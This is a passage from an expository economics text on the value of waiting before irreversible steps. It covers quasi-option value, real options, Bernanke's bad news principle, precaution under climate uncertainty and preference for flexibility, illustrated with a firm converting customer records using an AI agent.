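Laboratory experiments suggest that people do too little to prevent losses. *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity* describes an experiment by Krieger and Mayrhofer in which more prudent people invested less in prevention, as the one-period theory predicts. In another experiment, by Masuda and Lee, people put too little effort into prevention whether the loss came early or late. Masuda and Lee argued that the standard theory cannot explain this, and suggested that people misjudge the weight of probabilities. If that carries over to firms, the owner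 of the records is more likely to think too little than too much when she has no contractor to worry about. However, laboratory stakes are small, and a manager who answers to a board may behave differently.

### When the probability is a guess

So far the firm has known that p = 0.1. In practice it has to guess, but for a single job decided on expected value, uncertainty about p does not in itself change the best amount of thinking. If the firm thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the average is still 0.1.

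Whether it is worse to guess p too high or too low depends on whether the firm can undo the mistake. Suppose that the true p is 0.1 and the firm believes it is 0.02, five times too low. Without a backup, the firm thinks too little and loses about $1,370 compared with the best it could have done. If it guesses 0.5, five times too high, it loses about $750. With a backup, guessing too low costs only about $50, while guessing too high costs about $280. Only the product pL matters when there is no backup, so the figures for that firm are the same if it misjudges the loss by a factor of five instead of the probability. All these figures depend on the formula for T(b), but the reason for the difference is more general. A missed fault is cheap when there is a backup, so the main danger is wasted thought, but without a backup it is expensive compared with the thought that would have caught it.

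When the possible loss runs into millions, the guess at p can decide whether the firm should run the agent at all. If thinking finds at most 95 percent of faults and a missed fault would cost 3,000, thinking up to that limit and going ahead gains about 13 on average at p = 0.1 but loses about 47 at p = 0.5. The firm may find a fault by reading the instructions more carefully, but it won't learn how often instructions of this kind go wrong. It might learn that from the results of other firms' conversions, if it can wait for them.

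## What it is worth to wait for information before an irreversible step

The firm without a backup could also wait a year to see how other firms' conversions turn out. Suppose a missed fault now costs 200 (in thousands of dollars, as before) and, for the moment, that thinking reveals nothing. The firm believes that instructions like its own go wrong either 1 percent or 19 percent of the time, with equal odds, and in a year it will know which. Running the agent today gains 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 10 on average. If the firm waits, it will run the agent only if the rate is 1 percent, when the job gains 28, because at 19 percent the job would lose 8. Waiting therefore gains either 28 or nothing, which is 14 on average. Even if the firm values next year's money at 90 percent of today's, that is worth 12.6, more than the 10 from running the agent today.

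The usual test of a project is its net present value (NPV), which is the expected benefits minus the costs, with later amounts scaled down. The ordinary rule is to act if the NPV is positive. Here it is 10, so a firm following the rule would start today and be 2.6 worse off on average than if it had waited. The rule goes wrong because it compares acting now only with never acting. It leaves out the option of deciding next year, which the firm loses by starting.

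The scaling factor, here 0.9, is the discount factor d, the value today of one dollar received one period from now.

### Leaving land wild

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying the development of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain outcomes as certain. They considered a wilderness that people could develop but never restore, and whose value in its natural state might become clearer with time. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages, and ignores the chance of learning more, is too ready to develop. She overlooks the quasi-option value, which is the gain from delaying an irreversible step so that she can use new information later. Claude Henry published a similar argument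 in the same year and called the result the irreversibility effect.

Arrow and Fisher's value is called "quasi-option value" because the name "option value" was already in use. According to Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, Burton Weisbrod introduced the earlier term in 1964 for the extra worth of keeping something available when future demand or supply is uncertain, and later research attributed that extra worth to risk aversion. Quasi-option value exists even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

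Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model with two periods, now and the future. The planner knows what development would bring now but not what it would bring later. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so she does best to develop all of the land or none of it. By the start of the second period, research will have settled the uncertainty, whether or not she has developed. (The result can change if the news comes only from developing.)

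Let the land's future worth be W if it is still wild and F if it is farmland. A planner who leaves it alone and expects no news has to pick the future use by comparing averages, so she expects the larger of E[W] and E[F], where E means expected value. If she will know W and F before she chooses, she gets whichever turns out larger. The difference is the quasi-option value:

QOV = E[max(W, F)] − max(E[W], E[F])

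The quasi-option value (QOV) of waiting is never negative, because choosing after seeing the outcomes cannot do worse on average than choosing before. If farmland is expected to be worth more than wilderness in the future, the planner should farm now only if farming's present benefits exceed those of wilderness by more than the QOV. If no new information were expected, any excess would be enough.

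Fisher and Hanemann apply this to a wild relative of corn found high in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, and breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to produce. They put the benefit at $6.82 billion in the best case, with a one in four chance of any benefit at all. Developing the land could bring up to $7 billion, with a nine in ten chance of some benefit. On average, the future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Yet the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so development should wait unless its immediate advantage is larger than that. The probabilities are guesses, and Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", since searchers had already found the plant, so the example is more useful for showing how to do the calculation than for estimating what wild land is worth.

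Hanemann interpreted the quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, meaning what the news is worth if the planner leaves the land alone for now. For planners who should develop at once even though news is coming, the news is worth nothing, because they will have no decision left to make when it arrives. The formula still gives a positive quasi-option value in this case. The quasi-option value can therefore be more than the value of information in the whole decision, and it is never less. The value of information limits only how much the news can add to the best plan the planner could make without it.

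Arrow and Fisher thought of the quasi-option value as a tax on development, and Graham-Tomasi prefers this definition. The tax would be just large enough to make a planner who ignores future information develop only as much land as one who takes it into account. It equals the conditional value of information when the planner must develop all of the land or none of it, but the two can differ when the planner can develop part of it.

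### A project that pays two or nothing

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a simple example. A project costs 1 and pays either 2 or 0 in present value, with equal odds. The investor can pay now, or wait one period and learn which payoff she would get.

Acting now is worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0. If she waits, she pays only if she learns that the payoff is 2. This happens half the time and gains her 1. Both the outlay and the payoff come a period later, so waiting is worth d/2. She should therefore wait whenever d is above zero, although the ordinary rule would leave her indifferent. All of the d/2 is quasi-option value, because postponing the project without learning anything would still be worth zero.

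If the good payoff rises to 4, acting now is worth −1 + ½ × 4 = 1 and waiting is worth d × ½ × 3 = 1.5d, so waiting is better only if d exceeds 2/3. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, d falls to 2/3 after a little over eight years, so the investor should wait for news due next spring but not for news a decade away.

Traeger splits the 1.5d into two parts. If she postponed the project and learned nothing, she would still have a project worth 1, one period later, which is worth d today. He calls this the simple option value, or SOV. The remaining d/2 is the quasi-option value. She should act now only if

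NPV > QOV + SOV

With d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35, which is more than the NPV of 1, so she should wait. She loses 0.1 by waiting because the average gain of 1 arrives later, but she gains 0.45 from the news. If she compared the NPV with only the quasi-option value of 0.45, she would act now and give up 0.35.

### When part of the outlay comes back

The investor in Traeger's example loses her whole outlay if the project fails. Suppose instead that she can recover a share s of it, perhaps by selling the equipment. With payoffs of 2 and 0, acting now is worth −1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × s = s/2. Waiting is still worth d/2, so it is better only if d exceeds s. If success pays 4 instead of 2, acting now is worth 1 + s/2, and waiting is better only if d exceeds (2 + s)/3.

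| Share of the outlay recovered, s | Good payoff of 2: waiting wins if d is above | Good payoff of 4: waiting wins if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 (never) | 1 (never) |

In the last row, the investor gets her money back if the project fails, so she gains nothing by waiting and the ordinary rule works. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, which also uses a single number for the degree of reversibility, describes full reversibility as the only case in which economists have suggested that the rule gets the timing of an investment right.

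The share s is measured in today's money. If the refund arrives a period later, with the news, a refund of 90 percent is worth 0.9d today. Any partial refund is likewise worth less than d, so with a good payoff of 2 the investor should wait, however patient or impatient she is. With a good payoff of 4 and half the outlay refunded with the news, waiting is better if d is above 0.8.

### Why only bad news makes waiting worthwhile

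A good outcome is no reason to wait, since an investor who has already committed benefits from it too. Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, built a theory of business investment on this point. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, distinguishes what an investor already knows, what he will learn only after investing, and what he can learn by waiting. Waiting has a cost, since in his model the project becomes more expensive to build. The investor should go ahead only if

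cost of delay > probability that news will show the investment to be a mistake × average size of the mistake

In Traeger's example with a payoff of 4 and d = 0.9, half the time the investment loses 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5. Waiting delays a gain of 3 by one period the other half of the time, which costs ½ × 3 × 0.1 = 0.15 on average. Waiting is better by 0.35, as before.

Raising the good payoff from 4 to 10 leaves the gain from waiting at 0.5 and increases the cost of delay to 0.45. At 12 the cost of delay is 0.55, so the investor should act at once. If a failed project also leaves her with a cleanup bill of 1, the mistake costs 2 and the gain from waiting doubles. The gain from waiting thus depends on the size of the possible loss and not on the size of the good payoff, which economists call the bad news principle. A similar principle applies in models where the investor waits for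 a project's value to pass a threshold. *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* shows that the threshold can stay the same when profits change only in the range where they are already high.

Graham-Tomasi shows that the prospect of better information has no effect if every possible message would lead to the same decision, whether to go ahead or to hold back. A project that costs 1 and pays either 2 or 1.5 is worth doing whatever the news, and one that pays 0.5 or 0 never is. The good outcome must be good enough to make the investor go ahead, but improving it beyond that point adds nothing to the gain from waiting.

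Bernanke finds that even an investor who enjoys risk has more reason to wait when both very good and very bad news become more likely. He also finds that the size of a project's NPV is a poor guide to when to invest. With d = 0.9, an investor should wait for news before starting a project that costs $1 million and pays $4 million or nothing, although acting now would gain $1 million on average. But the investor should go ahead today with a project that costs $1 and is certain to pay $1.01.

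One more piece of news matters less to an investor who has already seen a lot. Bernanke compares an investor's beliefs to an urn of white and black marbles, where the share of white ones is the investor's estimate of the chance that things will go well. Each good result adds a white marble and each bad one a black marble. An investor with three white marbles out of four lowers his estimate from 75 to 60 percent after one bad result, while one with 75 out of 100 lowers it only to about 74 percent. The investor with four marbles therefore has much more reason to wait.

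To explain slumps, Bernanke imagines energy exporters forming a cartel that may not last. Firms can buy machinery that saves energy, which would be a mistake if the cartel broke up, or machinery that uses a lot of it, which would be a mistake if the cartel lasted. Investment can then collapse while firms wait to find out, even though buying machinery looks better than holding on to the money. Uncertainty that will not clear up soon has no such effect, because there is nothing to wait for. The OECD guide also lists an opportunity to learn as a condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

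### How far a project's value must exceed its cost

The price of copper changes every day, so an investor who waits a year before investing in a copper mine will know more but will still be unsure about the year after. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel dealt with this case in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the approach in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat the chance to invest as a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later, and value it much as traders value an option to buy a share.

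In the basic model, a firm can pay a fixed outlay I at any time, now or in fifty years, for a project worth V. That value rises and falls at random, with a yearly volatility of σ. The interest rate is r. While it waits, the firm misses the project's earnings, which are a share δ of the project's value each year. This is the payout rate, and it corresponds to the dividends that go to a shareholder but not to someone who holds only an option on the share. The firm should invest once V reaches the threshold

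V* = I × β/(β − 1)

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

If the project is worth V now, the right to receive one dollar on the day it first becomes worth H is worth (V/H)^β today. The larger β is, the faster this value falls as H rises. A plan to invest I when the project reaches H is therefore worth (V/H)^β × (H − I). A higher target brings a bigger profit, but the project takes longer to reach it and may never do so. V* is the target at which the plan is worth most.

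With an interest rate of 4 percent, a payout rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, r − δ is zero and 2r/σ² is 2. So β = ½ + √2.25 = 2, and the threshold for investing is twice the cost. If a project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, investing now gains nothing. Waiting to invest until its value reaches 150 is worth (100/150)² × 50 = 22.2, waiting until 200 is worth 25, and waiting until 300 is worth 22.2 again. If the project were already worth 150, investing at once would gain 50, but waiting until 200 would be worth 56.25.

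Delay reduces the present value of both what the firm receives and what it pays. *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* treats this as the real trade-off. In the example, raising the target from 150 to 200 lowers the project's present value from 66.7 to 50 and the outlay's from 44.4 to 25, so the firm gives up 16.7 to save 19.4. If the firm raises the target again to 300, it gives up another 16.7 to save only 13.9.

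| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | Required value as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 1.42 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 3.73 |
| 4% | 2% | 20% | 3.41 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 1.39 |

The well-known multiple of two depends heavily on the inputs. As the payout rate approaches zero, the multiple grows without limit, so a firm that loses nothing by waiting never invests. The formula also assumes that nobody else can take the opportunity first.

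Some evidence suggests that businesses behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with capacity decisions at Canadian copper mines. The data are inconsistent with the NPV rule, while the option model explains both the size and the timing of investments well. Copper mining is a favorable case, though, because a mine is hard to convert to another use and its owner can estimate volatility from past copper prices. The owner of a one-off software project would have to guess the volatility.

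### Whether the two option values are the same

Environmental economists and researchers studying business investment each derived a positive value for delaying an irreversible step. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, which appeared in a journal in 2000, that the two values are the same and that environmental economists could therefore borrow results from the theory of financial options. Paul Mensink and Till Requate replied in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases, and Fisher conceded this.

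An example from Dixit and Pindyck's book shows the difference between waiting for information and simply delaying. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 this year, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100 forever, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10 percent. Building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600. Waiting for the news and building only if the price is 300 is worth 773. Deciding today to build next year, whatever happens to the price, is worth 545.

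Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting for the news with the better of building now and never building, so their option value is 773 − 600 = 173. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting for the news and postponing without it, which is 773 − 545 = 227. This is the average loss that the news allows the firm to avoid. If the price falls, a factory that costs 1,600 will be worth only 1,100, and half of that loss of 500, discounted by one year, is 227.

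Fisher's proof subtracts the value of one best choice from the value of another and cancels the terms they share. The terms cancel only if a firm that expects no news would wait anyway. They don't cancel for the widget firm, which would build now if it expected no news.

Traeger gives the general relation between the two. When waiting is the best course and the NPV is positive, it reduces to

Dixit–Pindyck option value = QOV + SOV − NPV

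For the factory, this is 227 + 545 − 600, or 173 allowing for rounding. In Traeger's first example, with a good payoff of 2, the NPV and the simple option value are both zero, so Dixit and Pindyck's value and the quasi-option value are both d/2. With a good payoff of 4, the quasi-option value is still d/2, but Dixit and Pindyck's value is 1.5d − 1 if d is above 2/3 and zero otherwise.

A firm can use Dixit and Pindyck's value directly, waiting if it is positive and following the ordinary rule if it is zero. The quasi-option value is easier to misuse, because someone who saw that 227 is less than 600 might wrongly build the factory now. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) also objects that the quasi-option value does not respond to what the firm could earn today. If widgets sold for 400 this year and later prices were as before, building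 now would be worth 800 and the firm should not wait, but the quasi-option value would still be 227. The paper recommends dropping the concept of quasi-option value in applied work.

Traeger agrees that Dixit and Pindyck's value gives the simpler rule, but the quasi-option and simple option values together show how much the firm gains from new information and how much it loses by waiting. Both approaches lead to the same decision when used correctly. The quasi-option value is also the right one for comparing waiting with other ways of getting information, because it measures only the value of the information.

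### Waiting compared with thinking

The firm with the customer records can get information by waiting, which takes time, or by thinking, which takes effort. Bernanke's gain from waiting is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its size, and the gain from a little more thinking, p × min(a, L), is a similar product. Both gains fall to zero as the loss from undoing a mistake falls to zero.

Models usually cover either waiting for information or searching for it, but not both. In Tirole's model, no news arrives before the contract is signed unless the buyer looks for it. In most work on quasi-option value, news arrives at a fixed rate no matter how hard anyone looks for it, and Graham-Tomasi suggests making the amount learned depend on research spending.

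Someone who can both wait for information and look for faults will often find that doing one makes the other less useful. At the start, the firm gained 10 by running the agent at once and 14, a year later, by waiting, so it was right to wait if d was above 0.71. That assumed that looking for faults would find nothing. Suppose the firm can look for faults at the costs in the earlier sections. If it looks as much as it should and then runs the agent today, it expects to gain about 26.96. If it first waits to learn how often such instructions go wrong, it can look less when the rate is 1 percent and more when it is 19 percent, and it expects to gain 27.62 a year from now. Waiting is then worthwhile only if d is above 0.976, which for a one-year delay means an interest rate below about 2.5 percent.

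Waiting is worth most when thinking ahead can reveal little about what could go wrong. The firm may never find a fault by reading the instructions more closely if the fault depends on how another company's software handles merged accounts, but it may hear about the fault within months of another firm's conversion going wrong. This requires other firms to convert first and be willing to talk about their problems.

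## When irreversibility is not a reason to wait

Waiting to learn from other firms' conversions fails if every firm waits, because then there are no conversions to learn from. The argument for waiting also assumes that delay does no lasting harm and that the opportunity will remain. When one of these assumptions fails, it may be right to take an irreversible step early, though that is seldom a reason to think less before taking it.

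### Information that comes only from acting

*The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (Freeman, 1984) disputes Arrow and Fisher's conclusions about wild land. In its model, developing a piece of land brings a known benefit now and either a further gain or a loss later, and the development cannot be undone. Suppose the later result is equally likely to be a gain of 60 or a loss of 40. Waiting to learn which it is saves the planner 20 on average, but she gives up this period's benefit. So she should wait if that benefit is 10 and develop at once if it is 30.

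Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) that Freeman had confused the quasi-option value with the net benefit of leaving the land alone. The quasi-option value is 20 in both cases. The net benefit of waiting is 10 in the first case and −10 in the second, and Arrow and Fisher had never denied that it could be negative. But Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that nobody can estimate the quasi-option value separately and then add it to the analysis, because calculating it requires analyzing the whole decision.

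Freeman's other argument, which J. R. Miller and F. Lad made independently in the same year, was stronger. Sometimes the only way to find out what development will bring is to develop. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, as opposed to independent learning, where the information comes from another source. They accept that Arrow and Fisher's conclusions do not hold for dependent learning, and that this kind of learning strengthens the case for developing at least part of the land.

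Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Suppose that developing a whole field costs $100 million and that the oil is equally likely to be worth $150 million or nothing. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Developing the whole field now loses $25 million on average, so under the ordinary rule the company would leave it alone. But the company could develop a tenth of the field this year and the rest next year if it finds oil. The first tenth loses $2.5 million on average, but the chance to develop the rest is worth $20.25 million, so the company gains $17.75 million on average by taking a small irreversible step that would lose money on its own.

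The size of the step matters, and so does whether the company would get the information anyway. If it had to develop more than about 47 percent of the field to find out whether there is oil, it would do better to do nothing. If a government survey will show this next year, waiting is worth $22.5 million, and drilling now only wastes money.

Fisher and Hanemann doubt that learning often depends on development in the cases where people have used quasi-option value. The main uncertainty in those cases is usually about what development would destroy, and a botanist can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone felling the trees. Such research costs money but requires no development. Where learning does depend on development, they add, the right amount to develop depends on how quickly further development stops adding information. Freeman had assumed that any development, however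 little, reveals everything.

Taking a small step is a low-risk way to learn only if that step can't do much damage. A company that develops a tenth of an oil field risks a tenth of the money, but a blowout at its first well could pollute the same coastline as one at its fiftieth.

Learning by acting can reduce the need to think beforehand. Suppose the firm without a backup first converts a tenth of its customer records, so that a fault in the instructions would cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, and that this trial always reveals a fault if there is one. The firm should then spend about $190 on thinking instead of $1,490, and its total expected cost falls from $2,400 to about $690. The saving depends on the trial being representative. If no customer in the first tenth has two accounts, the trial won't reveal that the instructions merge such accounts, and the firm will merge them when it converts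 the rest.

### When delay is irreversible too

A government that will learn more later about how much harm carbon dioxide does may want to emit less today, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for a very long time and the damage may be permanent. But it may also want to invest less in pollution control, because the equipment has little other use and the money may turn out to be wasted. Kolstad (1996) studied this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

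Suppose a country can end its emissions for good by spending 100 on equipment. There is an even chance that the emissions are harmless. Otherwise, each decade of emissions does permanent damage. Let c be the expected damage per decade, given these odds. The country will learn in ten years whether the emissions are harmful, and it values money then at 0.9 of its present worth. Buying the equipment now costs 100. Waiting has an expected cost of c, plus 0.9 × ½ × 100 = 45 for buying the equipment later if the emissions prove harmful. So the country should wait only if c is below 55.

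Making either mistake easier to undo shifts this limit. If the country could sell unneeded equipment for half its price, building now would cost only 77.5 on average, and it should wait only if c is below 32.5. Without resale, the country should build now if c is 75. But if it could remove a decade's emissions for 60 after learning they were harmful, preventing the damage, waiting would cost an average of 27 + 45 = 72 and would be the better choice.

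Slow learning makes waiting less attractive, because the damage continues until the country learns the truth. If the chance of learning it is only one in four each decade, the limit on c falls from 55 to about 21. This can change the decision when the danger is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the damage cannot be stopped. If the chance of passing one is 2 percent per decade and the loss would be 2,000, c is 40. The country should wait if it will know the truth in ten years. But if it has only a one in four chance of knowing by then, waiting costs about 158 on average, compared with 100 for building now.

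Models of the climate problem differ on which irreversibility matters more. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) reports that Kolstad's model does not support precaution, because in it a country that has started controlling emissions cannot reduce the amount it controls. The paper also reports that Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed in 1997 that even a textbook model of global warming can imply higher emissions now when better information is expected. Saphores and Carr find no simple rule when uncertainty is small, because the two irreversibilities have opposite effects, but conclude that emissions should fall at once when uncertainty is large.

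Part of the disagreement is about what counts as irreversible. Gollier and colleagues point out that a country that emits too much today can still reach the same total by emitting less later. This becomes impossible only if its later emissions would have to be negative, which they thought unlikely. Persistent emissions make later cuts deeper and more expensive, but that is a cost of correcting the earlier decision, and it may be worth paying.

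When both acting and waiting can do lasting harm, knowing the truth early is worth more. If c is 20, the country should wait, at an expected cost of 65. If it knew the truth today, it would build only if necessary, at an expected cost of 50, so the knowledge is worth 15. If c is 60, the country should build at once, at a cost of 100, and the knowledge is worth 50. Research that gives an answer soon, rather than in ten years, is therefore most valuable where waiting is a bad idea.

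### When better information calls for a bigger first step

If a planner must take an irreversible step completely or not at all, the prospect of better information never gives her more reason to take it. Epstein (1980) proved this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, then considered the case where she can choose the size of the step.

His condition concerns how a slightly bigger first step affects the best result she can still achieve later. That effect depends on what she will believe by then. Better information spreads out her possible later beliefs, so she might end up 10 or 90 percent sure of something instead of 50 percent. If the bigger step does more harm, on average, when her beliefs are spread out, better information calls for a smaller first step, and if it does less harm, a bigger one.

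In symbols, x₁ is the first step, x₂ the later choice, and ξ the list of probabilities that she will then assign to the possible states of the world, zᵢ. The best result she can expect at that point is

J(x₁, ξ) = max over x₂ of Σ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ)

where U is her utility, a measure of how well off she is, and x₂ must be something that x₁ still allows. Epstein's condition is about ∂J/∂x₁, the effect on J of a slightly larger x₁. If it is concave in ξ, meaning that its value at an average of two beliefs is at least the average of its values at each, better information makes the best x₁ smaller or leaves it unchanged. If it is convex, which is the reverse, better information makes x₁ larger or leaves it unchanged. If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

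Suppose a planner can clear an extra hectare of forest today or wait until next year, when it is equally likely to be worth more as farmland or as forest. If it is worth more as farmland, clearing it today does no harm later, because she would have cleared it next year anyway. If it is worth more as forest, she loses the difference or pays to restore the forest, whichever is cheaper.

| Farmland's advantage next year | Price of restoring the forest | Later cost of clearing today, no news | Later cost of clearing today, with news | Effect of news on clearing today |
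|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 or −100 | Impossible | 40 | 50 | Clear less |
| +20 or −100 | 30 | 30 | 15 | Clear more |
| +20 or −10 | 30 | 0 | 5 | Clear less |

In the second row, the planner who gets no news restores the forest for 30 because forest is worth 40 more than farmland on average. With news, she has to restore it only half the time. Being able to restore the forest limits her losses from bad news, which makes clearing it today less risky. Mäler also finds no general rule when restoration has a fixed price per hectare, and suggests that this may be why serious scholars have disagreed about whether uncertainty justifies larger cuts in emissions today.

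Better information can justify a bigger first step even when that step is irreversible. In one of Epstein's models, a person spends her wealth over three periods. Spending is irreversible because she cannot save money she has already spent. Suppose she has $100,000, and whatever she saves in the second period will either quadruple or lose three quarters of its value by the third, with equal odds. If she will learn before the second period which will happen, she has a reason to keep more money until then. But knowing will also make her better off later, so she can worry less about the future and spend more now.

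Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes gambling a share of her wealth. If it is 1, she values every doubling of her wealth equally, and the two effects cancel out. If it is ½, the prospect of news reduces her first-period spending from $28,100 to $26,200. If it is 2, the prospect of news raises it from $28,900 to $29,700.

Gollier and colleagues studied a similar problem to see whether economics supports the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 put into international law. According to the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In their model, people use a product that may turn out to be toxic. They use c₁ now and c₂ later, a share δ of c₁ stays in the environment, and scientists learn more about x,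 the damage per unit, before people choose c₂. Society chooses c₁ to maximize

u(c₁) + E[max over c₂ of E v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))]

Here u and v are the utilities of consumption now and later. The inner E is the average over x, given what scientists have found, and the outer E is the average over what they might find.

Better science has two effects on how much of the product people should use today. They will be better off on average, because they can adjust their use to the danger, and this is a reason to use more now. However, they will use a lot more of it if the news is good, which exposes them to bigger surprises later. A prudent society prepares for that risk by using less today. Gollier and colleagues find that better information reduces c₁ only if prudence is at least twice as strong as risk aversion:

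P ≥ 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

A measures risk aversion and P measures prudence. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then at consumption level s, A is γ/s and P is (γ + 1)/s, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1, the same dividing line as in Epstein's savings model. The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small or if the damage can take only two values. For other risks, it is sufficient only for a particular family of utility functions. Gollier and colleagues show that with any other utility function, better information can lead to more or less use, depending on the risk.

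The cited estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and γ would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. If γ is above 1, then on these grounds alone the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of the product now.

They also calculated what happens when nobody can remove the product once it is in the environment, so that c₂ cannot fall below zero. With γ = 0.5, the best scientific information they consider cuts use today from 10 to 4 if removal is possible, and to less than 2 if it is not. With γ = 1, better information reduces use today only once the limit on removal starts to matter. With γ = 2, better information by itself raises use today, while the limit on removal lowers it, so a little more information sometimes lowers use and sometimes raises it. Irreversibility always favored caution in their model, but it did not always outweigh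 the opposing effect of better information.

Gollier and Treich conclude that the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis, because the irreversibility effect is only one of several effects. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize, but fails when people are unwilling to move consumption from one period to another. In Epstein's savings model, those people have high relative risk aversion, so the two assessments partly agree.

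For most firms, the wealth effect hardly matters, because news about one project barely changes how rich the owners are. Better information can still lead a firm that cares only about average profits to commit more. Epstein describes a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers later, when it has a better idea of the price. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm orders fewer machines and relies on hiring. If workers can't easily replace machines, it may order more, because it can later hire the right number of workers to run them.

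None of this weakens the case for thinking before the first step, because a person can always ignore what she has learned, whatever her attitude to risk. Learning something afterwards can replace that thinking only if she can still act on it. The firm without a backup will soon find out about the merged accounts, but it won't be able to separate them.

### When a rival can take the opportunity

In Traeger's example with a good payoff of 4 and d = 0.9, acting now gains 1 on average, and waiting is worth 1.35 if nobody else can take the project. If a rival might take it first, the investor should wait only if the chance of that is below about 26 percent.

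When a rival could take the project, both firms have a reason to hurry. Suppose that two firms want the project and only one can have it. If both wait and the news is good, each has an even chance of getting the project, so waiting is worth 0.675 to each. If one goes ahead today while the other waits, the first gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If both try today, each has an even chance, worth 0.5. Each firm does better by going ahead today whatever the other does, so both try today and expect 0.5 each, less than the 0.675 they would expect if both waited.

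The same threat lowers the threshold V* from the real-options model, the value a project must reach before a firm should invest in it. If each year a rival has a chance λ of taking the project and leaving the firm with nothing, 2r/σ² becomes 2(r + λ)/σ² in the formula for β. With an interest rate and payout rate of 4 percent each and a volatility of 20 percent, the threshold changes as follows.

| Yearly rate at which rivals take the project, λ | Required value as a multiple of cost |
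|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 1.60 |
| 10% | 1.46 |
| 20% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.21 |

As λ rises, the multiple falls toward 1, which is the ordinary NPV rule. It never falls below 1, so fear of a rival can justify investing earlier but not investing in a project with a negative NPV. This changes if losing the race would also harm the firm's existing business, because the firm would then lose money by doing nothing. The calculation also treats λ as fixed, but rivals are more likely to move when the project has become valuable, so the firm has even less to gain by holding out for a high price.

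A firm does not always lose something when a rival goes first. The firm with the customer records, for example, can learn from other firms' conversions while its own records stay unchanged, so going second is an advantage. In some markets, the first firm wins some of the customers but also shows other firms whether the product works. A firm in such a market has to weigh the customers it may lose by waiting against the mistakes it may avoid.

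A rival does not make a fault any less likely or any cheaper, so the benefit of a little more thinking is still p × min(a, L). But the firm may lose the job while it thinks. Suppose the customer records belong to a client who will hire whichever firm is ready first, and the firm without a backup would have to pay for any damage. If every $100 of thinking also brings a 1 percent chance of losing the client, the firm should spend about $570 on thinking instead of $1,490. It will then miss more than one fault in four instead of one in eleven. The firm can avoid part of this loss by working out what usually goes wrong in such conversions before any client asks for one.

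## Keeping a way back when not every case can be foreseen

Working out in advance what usually goes wrong helps only with faults that somebody can think of. But a firm can know that something might go wrong without knowing what. Tirole describes the parties to a contract as "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". In his model they respond by thinking through what might go wrong. They could also limit the damage from surprises by keeping a copy of the records, trying the agent on a few of them first, or signing a lease for one year instead of ten.

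### Choosing without a list of cases

Analysis of an uncertain decision usually starts with a list of everything that might happen, but a firm worried about cases nobody has thought of has no such list. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, found a way to start without one. He studied a person who chooses a menu (a set of options) today and picks one option from it later.

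For the firm with the customer records, the options are the formats it could use next year. If it converts the records and deletes the originals, it can use only the new format. If it keeps a copy of the originals, it can use either. As before, the new format gains the firm $30,000 if the instructions were sound and loses it $70,000 if they contained a fault. With the copy, the firm can go back to the old format but can't redo the conversion.

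| Menu | Sound instructions (90%) | Faulty instructions (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old format only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New format only | 30 | −70 | 20 |
| Either format | 30 | 0 | 27 |

The copy is worth up to 7 to the firm. Suppose an outsider knows nothing about the instructions but sees that the firm will pay for the copy. A firm that was certain it would want the new format would pay nothing for the copy. The outsider can infer that the firm thinks it might go back to the old format, even if nobody there can say what would make it do so.

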